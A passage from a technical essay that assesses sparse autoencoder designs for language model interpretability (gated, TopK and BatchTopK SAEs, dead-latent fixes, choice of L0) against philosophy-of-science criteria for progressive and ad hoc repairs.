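Its slope with respect to $a$ is $2(a - c) + \lambda$, which is zero when $a = c - \lambda/2$. The best activation is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, however strong the feature is. If $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the formula gives a negative number, but activations cannot be negative, so the best value is zero and the latent does not fire.

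Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 1$. An exact copy has no reconstruction error but pays a penalty of 1. An activation of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.75, so training settles on the worse copy. Weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones:

| Feature strength | Best activation ($\lambda = 1$) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
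| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

A heavier penalty increases the shortfall. At $\lambda = 2$ the shortfall is 1, so a feature of strength 1 disappears. How often the feature occurs makes no difference. If it is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the average loss is $p$ times the expression above, and multiplying by $p$ does not move the minimum.

Statisticians had known about shrinkage for decades. The name of the Lasso, a 1996 regression method with the same penalty, stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Wright and Sharkey (2024) point out the parallel in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and mention one of the statisticians' remedies, which is to let the Lasso choose the variables and then refit the regression without the penalty.

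### Correcting the magnitudes after training

Wright and Sharkey's repair uses the same idea. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In the first five of its six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the activations. They then gave every latent its own scaling factor and trained only these factors, with no sparsity penalty. This lowered the squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the reconstructions' damage to the model's predictions. When they also trained the decoder, the figures rose to 9% and 24%.

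They had to freeze the encoder because retraining any part of it without the penalty made far more latents active. Their method therefore cannot change which latents are active, and most of the reconstruction error remained.

The derivation also predicts that a latent for a feature of strength $c$ needs a scaling factor of $c/(c - \lambda/2)$, so weak latents should need larger corrections than strong ones, and frequency should not matter. Wright and Sharkey found that the prediction about strength held up reasonably well, with a correlation of −0.71 between a latent's factor and the logarithm of its strength. The prediction about frequency failed, because frequent latents needed larger corrections than rare ones. The correlation between the factor and the logarithm of frequency was 0.79, and it was still 0.65 when they controlled for strength.

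Wright and Sharkey had considered another cause of underestimation: interference from other features, which adds noise to a latent's input. This should affect rare latents most, but they found the opposite. The one-latent derivation may fail because it assumes that features hardly interfere with each other. In Lakatos's terms, the diagnosis has empirical content because it had testable consequences, but only some of them were confirmed.

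### Two paths through the encoder

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the peer-reviewed version of their April preprint, start from the observation that an ordinary encoder does two jobs. It detects whether a feature is present and estimates how strong it is. Detection needs the L1 penalty, since without it too many latents would fire, but in estimation the penalty only introduces a bias. The gated SAE therefore gives each job its own path:

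$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad z = \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The gate path computes $\pi$, which has one number for each latent. The gate $\mathbb{1}[\pi > 0]$ is 1 where that number is positive and 0 elsewhere. The magnitude path computes a second number for each latent from the same input, and $\odot$ multiplies the gates and magnitudes entry by entry. Each latent therefore takes its activation from the magnitude path if its gate is 1 and outputs zero otherwise. The decoder works as before.

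Two complete encoders would need twice as many weights. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ a multiple of the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$:

$$(W_{\text{mag}})_i = e^{r_i}\,(W_{\text{gate}})_i$$

Both paths then respond to the same direction, and the gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one, the rescaling $r_i$ and a second bias. Because they share a direction, the two paths are equivalent to a single encoder whose latents output zero up to a threshold and then jump to a positive value. JumpReLU SAEs later used that activation function directly.

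The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error of the gated SAE's actual output. The second is the L1 penalty, which now applies only to the gate path. The penalty acts on the positive part of $\pi$ because the gate is either 0 or 1 and has no slope for gradient descent to follow. For the same reason, no gradient from the first term passes back through the gate, and the penalty alone would close every gate.

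The third term, the auxiliary loss, prevents this. It measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input when given the positive part of $\pi$ in place of the activations, so a gate has to open when its feature is present. Because this calculation uses a frozen copy of the decoder, only the first term trains the decoder's directions.

The second and third terms are the original SAE loss applied to the gate path. The gate's values therefore still shrink, but the SAE uses only their sign. If a feature has strength 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the gate's value shrinks to 2.5, which is enough to open the gate, and the magnitude path can output 3. The SAE still misses a feature of strength 0.4, because the optimal value for its gate is zero. By this derivation, a gated SAE should measure strong features correctly but miss those weaker than $\lambda/2$.

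### What the gated SAE improved

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two designs on three language models. They used MLP neuron activations from a one-layer model, as Bricken and colleagues had done, and MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream from five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Google's Gemma-7B. The gated SAEs gave the better curve of loss recovered against L0 at all 15 sites in Pythia and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma. The attention results in Gemma were less regular.

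"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" measures shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, defined so that multiplying every reconstruction by $1/\gamma$ gives the best fit to the inputs. A value of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. This measure improves on Wright and Sharkey's comparison of the lengths of reconstructions and inputs, because a reconstruction that misses part of its input is shorter than the input even without shrinkage.

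The main result was that at many sites a gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as an ordinary one to recover the same loss. Readers can check this against the individual training runs listed in the April preprint by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The table pairs runs on Gemma-7B that recovered nearly the same loss. The ordinary SAEs had 196,608 latents and the gated ones 131,072.

| Site | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Latents alive | $\gamma$ |
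|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | Ordinary | 27.8 | 97.15% | 88% | 0.88 |
| | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 97% | 1.00 |
| MLP output, layer 20 | Ordinary | 56.8 | 87.23% | 97% | 0.89 |
| | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Attention output, layer 20 | Ordinary | 32.6 | 85.95% | 95% | 0.80 |
| | Gated | 14.8 | 85.85% | 92% | 1.00 |
| Residual stream, layer 6 | Ordinary | 25.4 | 97.90% | 39% | 0.98 |
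| | Gated | 4.3 | 97.83% | 98% | 1.00 |

At layer 20 the claim holds, and the ordinary SAEs had more live latents. At layer 6 the gated SAE needed only a sixth as many active latents, but this comparison is less fair because most of the ordinary SAE's latents had died. Dead latents probably also explain much of the gap in the residual stream at layer 27, where no ordinary SAE kept more than about 3% of its latents alive. Some of the largest gains in the preprint therefore have little to do with shrinkage.

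The ordinary SAEs also shrank as the derivation predicts. In the attention output at layer 20, $\gamma$ rose steadily from 0.72 to 0.88 as the penalty became lighter. For the gated SAEs, $\gamma$ stayed close to 1. However, a few runs of both designs gave values well above 1, which the derivation does not explain.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether gated latents were easier to understand. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia and seven judged 192 from Gemma, without knowing which design each latent came from. They looked for an explanation of when each latent fired, then rated the latent as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, $p = 0.06$). The researchers concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable.

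Gated latents scored 0.40 points higher on MLP outputs, but the study found no clear difference on attention outputs or the residual stream. A result in one of three subgroups is weak evidence unless somebody predicted it, and the shrinkage diagnosis gives no reason to expect an effect on MLP outputs alone. All the raters were authors or their colleagues, so the study provides little evidence about whether outsiders would find the latents interpretable.

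### Is correcting the magnitudes enough?

The most informative experiment in the paper tests whether the gated SAE does anything beyond removing shrinkage. On the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary trained SAE, then trained a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude, much as Wright and Sharkey had done. The resulting SAE had the same architecture as a gated SAE and no longer shrank activations, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the ordinary SAE and the gated one.

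The L1 penalty must therefore do harm that rescaling the activations afterwards cannot undo. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that it also leads an SAE to learn worse encoder and decoder directions. Their design uses a frozen copy of the decoder to keep the penalty from influencing the decoder's directions. When they let the auxiliary loss train the decoder instead, performance fell, as this explanation predicts.

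They also tested the decoder directions separately by discarding the encoders and reconstructing activations from each SAE's dictionary with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds a sparse combination of given directions step by step. The gated dictionaries had what they call a "small but real advantage" at most sparsity levels, but the best ordinary dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, did about as well as the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. The dictionaries therefore explain only a small part of the remaining gain, and most of it probably comes from the encoder being better at detecting which latents should fire.

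Rajamanoharan and colleagues discuss two rivals to that explanation. One is that ordinary SAEs tend to have many latents with tiny activations, which raise L0 without contributing much to the reconstruction. Removing these activations after training might close some of the gap. The rescaling experiment does not settle how much of the gap they explain, because its loss did not encourage switching weak latents off.

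The second rival explanation is that a gated encoder can represent things that a ReLU encoder cannot. In the paper's example, an input's component along a feature's direction is about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, when the feature is present. When it is absent, interference from other features gives a component around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 0 fires on half the inputs that lack the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to about 16%, but the latent then outputs only the distance above 1, so components of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 become 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Doubling the output gives 1, 2 and 3, which is right on average but exaggerates the differences. A latent that outputs zero below the threshold and the full value above it avoids this distortion.

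None of this involves the L1 penalty, so it is a second diagnosis, which blames the ReLU. Glen Taggart's parallel work gives this diagnosis some independent support. He got better SAEs with a similar activation function, although according to Rajamanoharan and colleagues he did not address the problems of the L1 penalty. The frozen SAE with corrected magnitudes also had the more flexible activation function and gained little from it, but an SAE might benefit more if its directions could adapt to that function during training.

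### Is the gated SAE ad hoc?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed gated SAEs to remove shrinkage, so a $\gamma$ close to 1 doesn't support their diagnosis. The curves of loss recovered against L0 are doubtful evidence too, because they very likely guided some of the team's choices during preliminary experiments. The team estimates that those experiments used about twice as much computing power as the ones it reports.

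The diagnosis explains the remedy, so the gated SAE is not ad hoc by Smid's standard. It is arguably ad hoc in Lakatos's sense, because nearly everything it improved lies on the curve its designers set out to improve. The gain that remains after correcting the magnitudes is on that same curve, and the controlled comparison comes from a single one-layer model. If that gain comes from pruning tiny activations or changing the ReLU, it doesn't support the claim that the penalty spoils an SAE's directions. The blinded study, which comes closest to testing whether gated latents match the language model's features better, found no clear improvement.

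But the diagnosis also had consequences that rescaling alone would not produce, and two of them were confirmed. Letting the auxiliary loss train the decoder made the SAE worse, and gated dictionaries were still slightly better when used with a different encoder. The second result concerns the quality of the dictionary directions, so it does not just repeat the original comparison. Carrier would probably count it as a second fact, though a small one.

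Better evidence came from Karvonen and colleagues, who later in 2024 trained gated and ordinary SAEs on their chess and Othello models. For every property of the board, they found the latent that detected it best, then averaged the detection scores, a measure they call coverage. Gated SAEs scored higher than ordinary SAEs with a constant L1 penalty. Coverage did not exist when Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the gated SAE, so this result is use-novel. However, the best SAE of any design reached a coverage of only 0.48 for the positions of chess pieces, while simple classifiers trained directly on the same activations reached 0.98.

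In the same experiments, Karvonen and colleagues also got these benefits without a gate by using *p*-annealing, which keeps the ordinary encoder and changes only the penalty. The penalty is the sum of the activations, each raised to a power $p$ that falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. For a latent with an activation of 5 and $\lambda = 1$, the shortfall at the end of training is about 0.03, compared with 0.5 under the L1 penalty. SAEs trained this way matched gated SAEs on coverage and corrected shrinkage about as well, although gated SAEs sometimes recovered more loss.

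The gate is one of two quite different changes that reduce the L1 penalty on large activations. Both produce latents that match known properties better, as one would expect if the penalty was at fault, so this result supports that diagnosis more than it supports the gated design. On this evidence the gated SAE was a modestly progressive repair, because it corroborated the claim that the L1 penalty distorts training in ways beyond shrinkage. The evidence that its latents are closer to a language model's own features comes from board games, and the blinded study did not extend it to ordinary text.

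Other researchers soon moved on to different remedies for shrinkage. Gao and colleagues compared gated SAEs, Wright and Sharkey's rescaling and Taggart's activation function with the original design. All three gave better curves than the original, but TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of latents, did best overall. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, still gives shrinkage as the reason for using TopK.

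## TopK SAEs, dead latents and the number of active latents

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the TopK SAE, which replaces the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps the *k* largest latents on each input. To stop latents from dying, they also changed the initialization and added a second loss. The TopK rule and the measures against dead latents do not depend on each other, so they count as two repairs under Carrier's definition of a single hypothesis, and each needs its own evidence.

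### Reviving dead latents

During training, Bricken and colleagues periodically gave new weights to dead latents, those that had stopped firing. They called this resampling, and it let a dictionary of a given size represent more features. But in the January 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Jermyn and Templeton reported that the share of dead latents rises with the size of the SAE. In very large SAEs, they wrote, more than half the latents could easily be dead even with resampling.

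They proposed **ghost gradients**, which give dead latents a training signal. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The SAE reconstructs the input as usual, leaving an error vector $x - \hat{x}$.
2. A second pass uses only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens. It replaces their ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and always has a slope, so even a silent latent receives a gradient.
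3. The procedure scales the output of this pass to half the length of the error vector, measures the squared difference between the two, and adds it to the loss at the same size as the ordinary reconstruction error.

The signal pulls dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. Jermyn and Templeton had very few dead latents, often none, but used roughly twice as much compute.

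Anthropic soon gave up ghost gradients. In February the team reported in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. By the March *Circuits Updates*, after fixing bugs and changing other parts of the procedure, it no longer saw a meaningful gain from ghost gradients. In April Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost gradients. The new procedure started each latent's encoder row as a copy of its decoder column and raised the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. It also let decoder columns grow to any length and made the penalty proportional to that length. The team had not tested every change separately, so it was unclear which ones kept the latents alive.

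Gao and colleagues did test two measures separately. They too started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, and they trained dead latents with an auxiliary loss. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the error, the SAE takes the dead latents with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them alone to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2,$$

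where $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. The idea is the same as in ghost gradients, but the extra loss adds only about 10% to the computation. The death rate of up to 90% without countermeasures comes from their tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model. With one or both measures, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. The SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 finished training with 7% of them dead.

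### Why latents die

There are two competing explanations for dead latents. One is failed optimisation: the language model has more features to find, but training silences some latents before they find them. Anthropic's February notes took this view and blamed the L1 penalty. The other is exhaustion, meaning that the dictionary is larger than the number of features, so the surplus latents have nothing to represent. The two diagnoses predict different things as dictionaries grow:

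| | Failed optimisation | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of live latents | Depends on how researchers train the SAE | Levels off, however they train it |
| Reconstruction error | Keeps falling if training keeps latents alive | Levels off once the dictionary covers the features |

The rising share of dead latents that Jermyn and Templeton reported fits either diagnosis. Anthropic's April result is harder to explain by exhaustion, because almost all the latents stayed alive under a new training recipe, and a recipe cannot add features to a language model. The loss also fell consistently as the team enlarged its dictionaries to several million latents.

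Falling error is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because larger dictionaries also reconstruct random noise better. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional noise, which contains no features, and the error was proportional to $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 3% of the error. On activations from GPT-2 small the exponent was about −0.26, and doubling removed about a sixth. The difference suggests that the extra latents captured real structure, though some of them may have split features that the dictionary already had, which also lowers the error.

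The L1 penalty cannot be the whole cause of dead latents. The OpenAI team's SAEs had no L1 penalty, and most of their latents still died without countermeasures. The missing gradient is a better candidate, because a latent gets no gradient from an input when either a ReLU or a TopK rule sets it to zero.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. The number of training tokens needed for convergence grew more slowly than the number of latents, roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Each latent therefore gets less training signal as the dictionary grows, and Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break. They lacked the computing power to train their largest SAE to convergence.

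On the four questions, the fixes do less well than the diagnosis behind them. Researchers designed the fixes to reduce dead latents, so low counts of dead latents support none of them. The fixes also came with little explanation. Jermyn and Templeton explained how ghost gradients bring a latent back but not why it had died, and the OpenAI team recommended its initialisation because it worked. These fixes are therefore ad hoc by Smid's standard, although researchers later offered a formal account of dead latents. The prediction most worth testing was that revived latents would learn to represent something, and the comparison with noise supports it. But this result supports the general diagnosis of failed optimisation, and it would equally support any method of keeping latents alive. The individual fixes made much larger SAEs practical but added almost no testable content of their own.

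### Keeping the k largest latents

The activation rule has a much clearer rationale. The TopK encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The decoder is the same as before, and training adds the auxiliary loss. If four latents have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0.4 and $k$ is 2, the SAE keeps the 5 and 3 unchanged and sets the others to zero. In the one-latent derivation of shrinkage, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would turn feature strengths of the same sizes into activations of 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. These are less accurate for the strong features and leave three latents active.

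Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced TopK autoencoders in 2013. Gao and colleagues applied them to language models to get rid of the L1 penalty, which they blamed for shrinkage and for controlling the number of active latents only roughly. Fixing that number in advance makes the penalty unnecessary, and researchers can set L0 directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ until they get the sparsity they want.

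To test for shrinkage, the team ran an input through a trained SAE, recorded which latents were active, froze the decoder and searched for the positive activations that reconstructed the input best. In ReLU SAEs, these activations tended to be higher than the encoder's, as expected if the L1 penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and were not biased in either direction. Correcting the activations improved the reconstructions of both designs but closed only part of the gap between them. The experiment on gated SAEs with corrected magnitudes gave a similar result, so in both cases the L1 penalty seems to worsen reconstruction in a way that rescaling the activations afterwards cannot fix.

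With 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK had a better tradeoff between error and L0 than the ReLU design and about the same as the gated SAE. With L0 fixed at 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Anthropic's researchers checked the result that same month and reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that TopK and gated SAEs performed similarly and that both improved very significantly on their standard design. They had put less work into optimising the two newer designs and had left out the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

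That last detail shows that TopK improves the curve without the auxiliary loss. Most of the ReLU, gated and other SAEs that the OpenAI team used for comparison also had few dead latents, no more than its TopK SAEs, because the team had used resampling or gradually increased the penalty. The new activation rule therefore does not explain the low rate of dead latents.

### Measures beyond the curve

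Gao and colleagues compared SAEs in several other ways, because they did not regard better curves as the goal. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs damaged the language model's predictions less than other designs did. The training loss did not reward this, because it contained no information about the model's predictions.

The team also assembled 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs. However, the team found the measure noisy, and because it uses each latent's score before the TopK rule is applied, a latent can do well even on inputs where it isn't active.

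A third test used Neuron to Graph, a program that turns text on which a latent fires into simple token patterns and checks them on new text. For TopK latents, these patterns caught over 1.5 times as many of the latent's activations as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. The researchers took this as a sign that TopK latents have fewer spurious weak activations. The finding fits their diagnosis, because TopK keeps only the largest scores.

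Their last measure is less informative about TopK because they did not report the figure for ReLU SAEs. They removed one latent at a time and recorded how widely the change spread across the model's predictions for the current and following tokens. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for a single channel of the residual stream, so latents have more specific effects than raw activations.

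Higher values of $k$ made latents harder to describe with token patterns, but improved the classification scores and made the effects of removing a latent more specific. None of these trends held as $k$ approached 768, the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations. At those values, many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

The researchers trained the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. They then looked at random inputs on which latents fired, to see whether the latents were monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one thing. They judged that a large fraction of the activations were not yet adequately monosemantic, especially in GPT-4. Low error and few dead latents had not been enough to make the latents reliably monosemantic.

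### A fitted law for the error

Because TopK fixes the number of active latents exactly, the team could measure how the error depends on $k$ and on the number of latents $n$ separately. For GPT-4 they fitted this formula, where the logarithms are natural and an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the mean activation:

$$L(n,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \log k\big)$$

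The formula is easier to read as a sum of two powers:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha}\,k^{\beta_k}\,n^{\beta_n + \gamma \log k} + e^{\zeta}\,k^{\eta}$$

With the fitted values filled in, it becomes

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017 - 0.042 \log k} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term is the part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets its overall level, and $\beta_k$ and $\beta_n$ set its basic dependence on $k$ and $n$. The interaction coefficient $\gamma$ matters most. Because it is negative, enlarging the dictionary helps more when more latents can be active at once. At $k = 32$ the exponent of $n$ is −0.16, so doubling the dictionary reduces this term by about 11%. At $k = 128$ the exponent is −0.22 and the reduction is about 14%. Allowing more active latents also reduces this term in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents, because the interaction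 then outweighs the positive $\beta_k$.

The second term does not contain $n$, so it is an error that no enlargement of the dictionary would remove. It falls slowly as $k$ rises, because $\eta$ is slightly negative. The formula gives these errors:

| Number of latents | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| About 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| About 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
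| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The error floor in the last row cannot be literally true, because an unlimited dictionary can reconstruct everything perfectly. Gao and colleagues therefore expected no floor, but they included one because the formula fitted much worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations have components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured part behaves like noise. The experiment on random noise gives this limited support, since the error fell very slowly as the dictionary grew.

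The fitted law has some excess content, because it predicts an error for combinations of $n$ and $k$ that nobody has trained. But none of this content follows from the diagnosis behind TopK. That the L1 penalty biases activations implies nothing about the values of the six coefficients, and the error floor surprised the people who made the diagnosis. By Worrall's rule, the errors used to fit the coefficients cannot also count as evidence for the law. The 16-million-latent SAE would have been a good test, but the team could not include it in the series because it had not converged.

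The law is therefore better understood as a measurement that the TopK rule made easier. Anthropic had studied scaling in April with ReLU SAEs, but its measure combined reconstruction error with the L1 penalty, which makes it harder to separate the effects of dictionary size and sparsity.

### The same number for every input

The TopK rule assumes that every token needs the same number of latents. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and thought it better to fix the average number across tokens. Two of their results also gave reason to doubt the assumption. Their SAEs reconstructed tokens late in a text less well than early ones, perhaps because later tokens carry more features. And the two densest latents in their GPT-2 SAEs, which track how far into the text a token is, seemed to be pushed out of the top k by other latents on tokens where they should have fired.

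TopK SAEs also adapt to the particular $k$ used in training. If a researcher allows more active latents after training, the error falls slightly and then rises sharply. Training on two values of $k$ at once fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda relaxed the assumption by keeping the $m \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $m$ inputs. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two inputs, with activations of 9, 8, 7 and 4, 1, 1. TopK keeps 9 and 8 from the first input and 4 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 4, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one.

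This makes an input's active latents depend on the other inputs in its batch, which would be awkward for a researcher studying a single sentence. After training, the SAE therefore uses a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over batches.

A derivation in *Priors in Time* (2025) makes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK precise. A limit on active latents sets a threshold, and a latent is worth activating only if it reduces the error by more than that threshold. TopK sets a separate threshold for each input, at whatever level leaves $k$ latents active, while BatchTopK sets one threshold for the whole batch. BatchTopK still treats the latents of different inputs as independent, although tokens in the same text are related.

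On activations from Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at every $k$ the researchers compared. It also reconstructed better than JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, but $k = 16$ was the only setting where it damaged the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU. The gain over TopK confirms the OpenAI team's expectation that fixing the average number of active latents would work better than fixing the number for each input. But the gain was measured on the usual curve of reconstruction against sparsity, and in 2025 two researchers showed that this curve can make the wrong SAE look better.

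### Wrong latents with good reconstructions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value for a given set of activations, which is the average number of features present. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and report results for several values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too few active latents learns mixtures of features, and that these mixtures reconstruct the activations better than the true features would.

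A simplified case shows why. Suppose features A and B both have strength 1, and L0 is so low that the SAE uses no latent for B. B is present on a share $q$ of the inputs that contain A and a share $p$ of the inputs that do not. The decoder's bias can add an amount $p$ of B to every reconstruction, which minimizes the squared error when A is absent. When A is present, the best amount is $q$, so A's latent lowers the error by adding $q - p$ of B's direction to its own. With $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.3$, the average squared error from B on inputs with A falls from 0.33 to 0.24. If B is less common when A is present, $q - p$ is negative and A's latent subtracts some of B.

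In a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away. The latents for four of the features each took on some of the fifth when it was positively correlated with them, and a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative.

They then used a model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Setting L0 too low affected every latent. Setting it too high also produced mixed latents, but many others were still correct. Lowering L0 during training from too high a value recovered the features, but raising it from too low a value did not.

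Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. The proof and the toy experiments assume that features are fixed, perpendicular directions and that each input has a well-defined number of active features. If a language model's features don't fit these assumptions, the model may not have a single true L0.

To look for the right L0 in real language models, they measured how similar the decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$ are to each other on average:

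$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions resemble each other and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the toy models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best at about the same L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

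The agreement with probing is good evidence because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labelled data, but it is less clear-cut than the toy result. In one layer of Gemma, the lowest value lay in a long, shallow stretch of the curve, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on the point just before the jump. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly too low.

This is a serious problem for comparing designs, because a perfect SAE would score worse than a flawed one at an L0 below the true value. The gains of TopK and BatchTopK at low L0 may therefore come partly from mixing features more effectively. Gao and colleagues had already seen classification scores rise and then fall as $k$ increased, which fits a best value in between.

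### Latents near the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that raising $k$ can make latents less likely to fire on paraphrases of texts that activate them. They call how often a latent fires on such paraphrases its sensitivity. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. For latents that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, which they call rare, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made almost no difference, and reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell.

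Their explanation is that a larger $k$ brings the scores of latents near the cutoff closer together. At $k = 128$, the lowest-scoring latent kept and the highest-scoring latent dropped had nearly equal scores on 54% of examples, compared with about 10% at $k = 32$. A small change of wording can then swap them. If this is right, the latents closest to the cutoff should be the ones that disappear. On the paraphrase, 94% of the closest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the most distant group.

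The diagnosis also suggested adding a loss to keep a text's active latents ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to design it, the loss raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and left reconstruction almost unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B it made no real difference. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's less crowded cutoff, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had the most crowded cutoff of the three models, and its sensitivity, already 0.93, rose only 1.7 percentage points.

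The experiment provides limited evidence about SAEs in general use because the researchers trained on 10 million tokens, far fewer than is usual, and measured sensitivity on an average of each text's activation vectors, although the SAEs had learned to reconstruct the vectors of single tokens. A latent that stops activating when a text is paraphrased is also not always faulty, because some latents track particular words.

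The results seem to conflict with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that most SAEs have too few active latents. Both could be right, since the two groups measured different things. A higher L0 may give latents cleaner directions but also activate more latents that barely clear the cutoff. In that case, no single value of $k$ would be best on both measures.

### How the TopK rule fares

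TopK's designers knew about shrinkage and wanted to control L0 directly, so the absence of bias in the refinement test and the exact value of L0 are only weak evidence for the method. Their diagnosis that the L1 penalty is a poor substitute for counting active latents explains why TopK works, and the TopK rule is not ad hoc in Smid's sense.

The diagnosis also had consequences beyond those aims. If the penalty harms training in ways other than shrinkage, correcting the activations of a ReLU SAE should not be enough to match TopK, and it was not. TopK latents also had fewer unexplained weak activations, and TopK reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions less at equal error. The training loss did not target these relations, so Carrier would accept at least one of them as a second fact. They support the diagnosis more than the TopK rule itself, because gated SAEs perform about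 as well on the curve with a different mechanism.

The weak part of TopK's design is that it fixes the number of active latents per token. This assumes that all tokens have equally many features, which the OpenAI team doubted from the start. BatchTopK removed the assumption and improved the reconstructions, so it successfully corrected a known fault, but it added little else that researchers could test. TopK counts as progressive because of what it confirmed about the L1 penalty. It is harder to tell whether its latents are closer to a language model's features, and reconstruction error cannot settle this if a wrong dictionary can have lower error than the right one.

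## JumpReLU SAEs and high-frequency latents

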